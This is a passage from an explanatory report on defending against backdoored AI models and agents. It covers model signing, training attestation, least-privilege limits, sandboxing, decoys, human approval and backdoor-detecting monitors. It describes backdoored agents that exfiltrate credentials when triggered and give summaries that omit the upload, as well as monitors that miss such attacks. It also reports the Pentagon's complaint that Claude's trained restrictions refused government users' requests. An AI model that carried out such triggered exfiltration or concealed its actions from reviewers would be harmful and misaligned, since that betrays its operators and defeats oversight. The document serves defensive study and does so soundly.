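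The usual alternative to a Chinese open-weight model is a closed American one, which the customer can't inspect. A company that downloads weights can keep using the same file for years, whereas the provider of a closed model can replace the model overnight under the same name, or serve one customer a different version from everybody else. Banerjee and Aarne recommend standards for proving to users which model and system prompt they are using. But a provider that discovers a backdoor in its closed model can also withdraw the model everywhere at once.

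### Two exclusions under one American law

The US government has acted against both a Chinese developer and an American one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order dates from 24 July 2026, but the government published it only on 20 October. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, but it excludes national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

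The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, and that South Korea restricted it on government computers in February 2025. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the American order cites a risk to sensitive information. This risk applies most directly to DeepSeek's own online service. A downloaded copy on an agency's server does not send data to DeepSeek unless something makes it. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that products from other suppliers will be hard to track, and some of those suppliers may not know everything their models descend from.

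The House chairmen want to go further. Their report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). China has shown similar suspicion of American software, for example in its warning about Claude Code.

The American company excluded under the 2018 act is Anthropic. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law defines such a risk as the chance that any person, foreign or not, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise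 manipulate" a product in order to spy on it or disrupt it.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. He noted that restrictions the company trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for its views, and found that the exclusion resulted from the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term.

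Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled against a separate designation in August, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That designation rested on a different law, so the two decisions do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the Washington case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

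The restrictions in this dispute were not a backdoor, which does its harm because the customer doesn't know about it. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits, and a user can see when Claude refuses a task. But the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer, since all of them shape how their models respond and customers can't easily undo it. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain about what it covers.

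### Proposals for government testing

Some researchers want governments to test how easily an attacker could compromise a developer, whatever its reputation. In a 2025 paper on preventing AI sleeper agents, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a $250 million pilot run by a new AI Security Office. Red teams would test leading laboratories by trying to tamper with their data and later training, and blue teams would assess tools for preventing such attacks. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and spend about 80% of its money on outside work. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a programme costing several billion dollars.

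The precedent for this is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked American military networks and infrastructure using publicly available tools. The weaknesses it exposed helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne also cite the exercise, and propose that intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems while private specialists try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

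They also propose voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled people with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. They expect the higher levels to need further research.

Staffing such work could be difficult. Tim Fist argued in testimony to Congress that it needs people who have built or tested the largest models, most of whom work outside government. He suggested employing them at the National Institute of Standards and Technology because it can hire flexibly and pay relatively well.

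These exercises would show whether an attacker could plant a backdoor at a particular laboratory and whether the staff would notice. They would not certify the laboratory's finished models, and they would not cover Chinese developers or altered copies on public hubs. They would also do little about a backdoor the government itself had ordered. Banerjee and Aarne want the detailed results kept secret so that attackers can't learn from them, and only anonymised lessons shared among the companies. A buyer in another country would then have to trust the American government as well as the American developer.

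## How can users limit the harm from a model they cannot clear?

Users can limit the harm mainly by restricting what the agent can do, which helps regardless of how the backdoor got into the model. They can also check the model before using it, but those checks catch only some kinds of tampering, and a backdoor planted by the developer will usually get past them. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as saying "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft likewise recommends its own scanner as one part of a wider defence.

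In the earlier formula for expected harm, checks before use lower *P*(*B*), the probability that the model contains a backdoor. Limits on the agent do not change that probability, but they lower *H*, the harm the backdoor does when it fires.

### Checking that the file is the right one

To sign a model, the publisher's software calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of every file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If both checks pass, the user has the files the publisher signed. A hash posted on a download page gives weaker protection, because an intruder who can replace the model there can often replace the hash too.

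The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers free software that signs models of any size and format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first full release in April 2025. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair or through Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an identity such as an email account. The instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require users to state whose signature they expect. This matters because a stranger can put a valid signature on an altered copy.

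A signature protects against changes made after signing, whether on the hub, during the download or in the company's own storage. It would expose a later Lazarus edit, and also an altered chat template if the signature covers the file containing it. Pogorelec reports Microsoft's warning that models a company developed itself are exposed too, so the company should also sign its own fine-tuned models and check the signature each time it loads one. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), recommends keeping a registry of the exact versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. Somebody has to look after the keys and approve each update, but the work is modest.

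The same agencies warn that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. A signature is therefore still valid if the supplier planted a backdoor before signing, an employee poisoned the training data, or the developer unknowingly collected poisoned web pages. A third party that compresses the model has to sign the new file itself, so the user has to trust that party too.

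### Records of what went into a model

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that CISA, the American cyber security agency, and its G7 partners have agreed on the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems, including a system's models, datasets and suppliers. The list is voluntary. If a base model turned out to contain a backdoor, a company with good records could quickly find every product built on it.

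*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a more detailed record that covers the dataset versions, training scripts, settings, hardware, and start and end times. The developer signs these claims and attaches them to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can pass them off as the record of a different file. The signature shows who made the claims but doesn't prove that they are true. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering the hashes of the datasets in a permanent log before training begins, which would stop a developer from rewriting the record later but not from training on other data.

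A user could check the model by repeating its training. NCSC-NZ's guidance recommends "reproducible builds", in which developers release the components and instructions users need to build the model themselves. This is realistic for a small model, but few users could afford it for a leading one. The copy also might not match the original exactly, because different processors do arithmetic slightly differently.

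### Proving how a developer trained a model

Researchers have looked for ways to verify a training run with less computation than repeating all of it. In Proof-of-Learning, the developer saves copies of the weights during training, along with the data used between them, and a verifier repeats a few stretches to check that the results match the saved weights. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to forge records that pass this check, using less computation than honest training.

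Zero-knowledge proofs, a stricter alternative, let a developer prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about the data. The survey still describes such proofs of training as prototypes, and the main obstacle is speed. One method takes up to a second for each training step of a model with only 10 million weights.

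Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, came closer to a practical method. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, together with a hash of the data. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On a model with 2 billion weights, the software slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. When it repeated 1% of steps, it almost always caught undeclared data if there was enough for a known poisoning attack.

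Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the training run, and the result depends on this. If the software repeats each step with probability *r*, and the developer used undeclared data in *k* steps, the chance of repeating at least one of those steps is

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

With *r* at 1%, this is about 92% for 250 steps but only 10% for ten. Repeating 30% of the steps would raise the figure for ten to 97%, but at a much higher cost. The method also assumes that the developer can't tamper with an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines. All the tests used one or two processors and models far smaller than the leading ones.

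Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only which data the developer used. A developer that declared a dataset containing poisoned examples would pass, and somebody would still have to find those examples among billions of others. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verifying the training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. The proof also starts from a given set of weights, so if those came from another company's base model, it would not reveal a backdoor already in them.

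### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits on an agent's actions apply whether the backdoor came from poisoned data, an edit to the weights, a template or a skill. They also reduce the harm from prompt injections and ordinary mistakes. The Hacker News reports that the damage from a Lazarus backdoor depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the edit.

The principle of least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, describes an organisation whose purchasing agent has broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The records look normal because these actions came from a trusted account.

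The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad access, and should check permissions at each action instead of once at startup. They also warn about keys that never change or that several agents share. A key that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief. These measures take continuing work, since somebody has to find out what access each job needs, issue separate credentials and deal with jobs that fail because the agent lacked a permission.

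The guidance goes further and recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This would prevent most serious harm, but it would also rule out much of what companies want agents for. A software company, for example, would get little use from a coding agent that couldn't work on important code.

Isolated execution means running the agent in a container or virtual machine, separated from the rest of the company's systems. A destructive command then damages only a disposable copy of the work environment. The company has to set up that copy with the right programs and test data, and keep it up to date. Isolation protects only what is outside the container, so an agent can still leak a customer database if somebody has copied it into the container.

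An administrator can limit where data can go by blocking all outgoing connections except those to an approved list of sites, such as the company's code repository and a source of software libraries. Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection, so Qwen's upload failed. Most coding agents need some connections, and the list takes effort to maintain because developers regularly need new sites. The restriction does not prevent harm inside the network, such as deleted files.

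### Decoys and human approval

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that gives access to nothing. An administrator puts it where a thief would expect to find a real one, and sets up an alarm for any attempt to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so false alarms should be rare. If each machine has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which machine the thief took it from.

Decoys are easy to create, but somebody has to keep track of them and respond quickly to an alarm. They work however the backdoor was inserted, although only after something has leaked and only if the thief tries the decoy. The alarm also doesn't show whether the cause was a backdoor, a prompt injection or ordinary malware. The company has a chance of finding out only if it kept the agent's log and the exact model files the agent was running.

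Human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens. TechInformed's summary of the six agencies' guidance lists system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as actions that should need approval. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

The time needed for human review depends on how many actions require approval. Suppose a company runs 50 jobs a day with 200 tool calls each, and a person takes 30 seconds to review a call. Reviewing every call would take about 83 hours a day, while reviewing only two high-impact calls per job would take 50 minutes. Requesting approval less often also gives people less reason to switch to automatic approval. The reviewer has to see the call itself, because a backdoored model's summary may omit it.

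### Can software watch the agent instead?

An automated monitor could review far more actions than a person, but tests of such monitors have had mixed results. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every upload by their date-triggered agents, while most of the guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* missed nearly everything.

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested whether a detector trained on one model would work on another. He collected 1,198 records of agents performing tasks with six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Half the records came from compromised agents. He calculated 51 features for each record, such as how long the steps took, which tools the agent used and how much data it read. For each model, he trained a detector on 160 of its records and tested it on 40 new records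 from every model.

| How Sanna trained the detector | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| On one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| On all six models | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| On all six, with the model's name as an extra feature | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Half the records were compromised, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and a detector trained on one model did no better than that on the others. Sanna reports that accuracy fell by 43.4 percentage points and attributes the fall mainly to timing, which varied a great deal between models. But he reached all six models through an online service, so some of the variation may have come from the providers' computers and networks.

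Telling the detector which model it is watching, as Sanna recommends, made little difference in his tests. A detector trained on all six models was already 89.8% accurate, and adding the model's name raised accuracy by 0.8 points, or about two more of the 240 test records classified correctly. Both detectors had seen every model during training, so neither result shows that a monitor would work on a new one. A company that changed models would need fresh examples, and Sanna suggests 200 for each model, half of them from compromised agents.

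The data are not very realistic, especially as a test for backdoors in weights, which the study explicitly excludes. Sanna simulated poisoned training by putting three to five examples of malicious behaviour in the model's instructions. For the other attack, he replaced the agent's tools with versions that secretly copied data. He also checked that every compromised record differed measurably from normal in at least two features, which removed the cases that would have been hardest to detect. In the simulated poisoning, agents opened an average of 12.3 files, compared with 2.1 normally. A backdoor that adds one tool call to an otherwise normal job would probably be much harder to detect from these features.

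Compromised sessions would also be far rarer in practice. Sanna estimates that a company with 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them compromised, would miss seven compromised sessions and wrongly flag 703 normal ones. Only about one alarm in nine would be real. If only one session a day were compromised, the company would have to look through more than 700 false alarms to find it. These figures may be optimistic, because they imply an accuracy of about 93%, higher than the 90.6% he reports.

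This kind of monitor could help decide which sessions a person should review first, but letting it replace the limits on access would be risky. According to TechInformed, the six agencies recommend several independent monitors that compare the agent's account of its work with the system's logs. That comparison would at least catch an agent whose summary leaves out an upload.

### One stolen credentials file

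In the earlier example, a coding agent reads a certain comment in a library and sends a file of credentials to an outside server. Suppose the supplier planted the backdoor before signing the weights. The table covers each measure on its own.

| Measure | Effect on the theft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the supplier's signature | None | The supplier signed the model with the backdoor in it |
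| Safetensors and a malware scan | None | The model file contains no malicious code |
| Bill of materials | None | It lists the datasets but doesn't show that one contains poison |
| Reading the agent's summary | Probably none | The summary describes the bug fix and may omit the upload |
| Keeping real credentials out of the agent's reach | Prevents it | The file isn't there to send |
| Isolated container | Prevents it if the credentials are outside | The agent can't read files outside the container |
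| Approved list of network addresses | Prevents it | The attacker's server isn't on the list |
| Human approval of outgoing traffic | Prevents it if the reviewer refuses | The call waits for a decision |
| Monitor that can block calls | Prevents it if the monitor recognises the upload | The harness never executes the call |
| Logs that somebody reads later | Reveal it | The data has already gone |
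| Decoy credential in the file | Reveals it if the thief tries the decoy | The real credentials have gone too |
| Credentials that expire quickly | Limit the damage | The thief has little time to use them |

The most dependable measures are keeping credentials away from the agent and restricting its network access, because neither requires anyone to recognise the attack. An agent usually needs some credential, for example to save its changes, but the company can give it one that works only for the repository it is working on and expires when the job ends. If the network restrictions also block an attempt to send data out, the company can find that attempt in the log of refused connections, whereas a signature check or a scan would not have revealed it.

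The first row would change if a stranger had altered the model after the supplier released it, because a company that required the supplier's signature would have rejected the copy before running it.

A different payload would change the table much more. If the backdoor made the agent leave a subtle flaw in the login code, there would be no stolen file, unusual connection or use of a decoy to detect. The agent needs to edit that code to do its job, so the company can't forbid the edit. It would have to test and review the agent's changes as carefully as it would a stranger's, which would reduce the time the agent saves.
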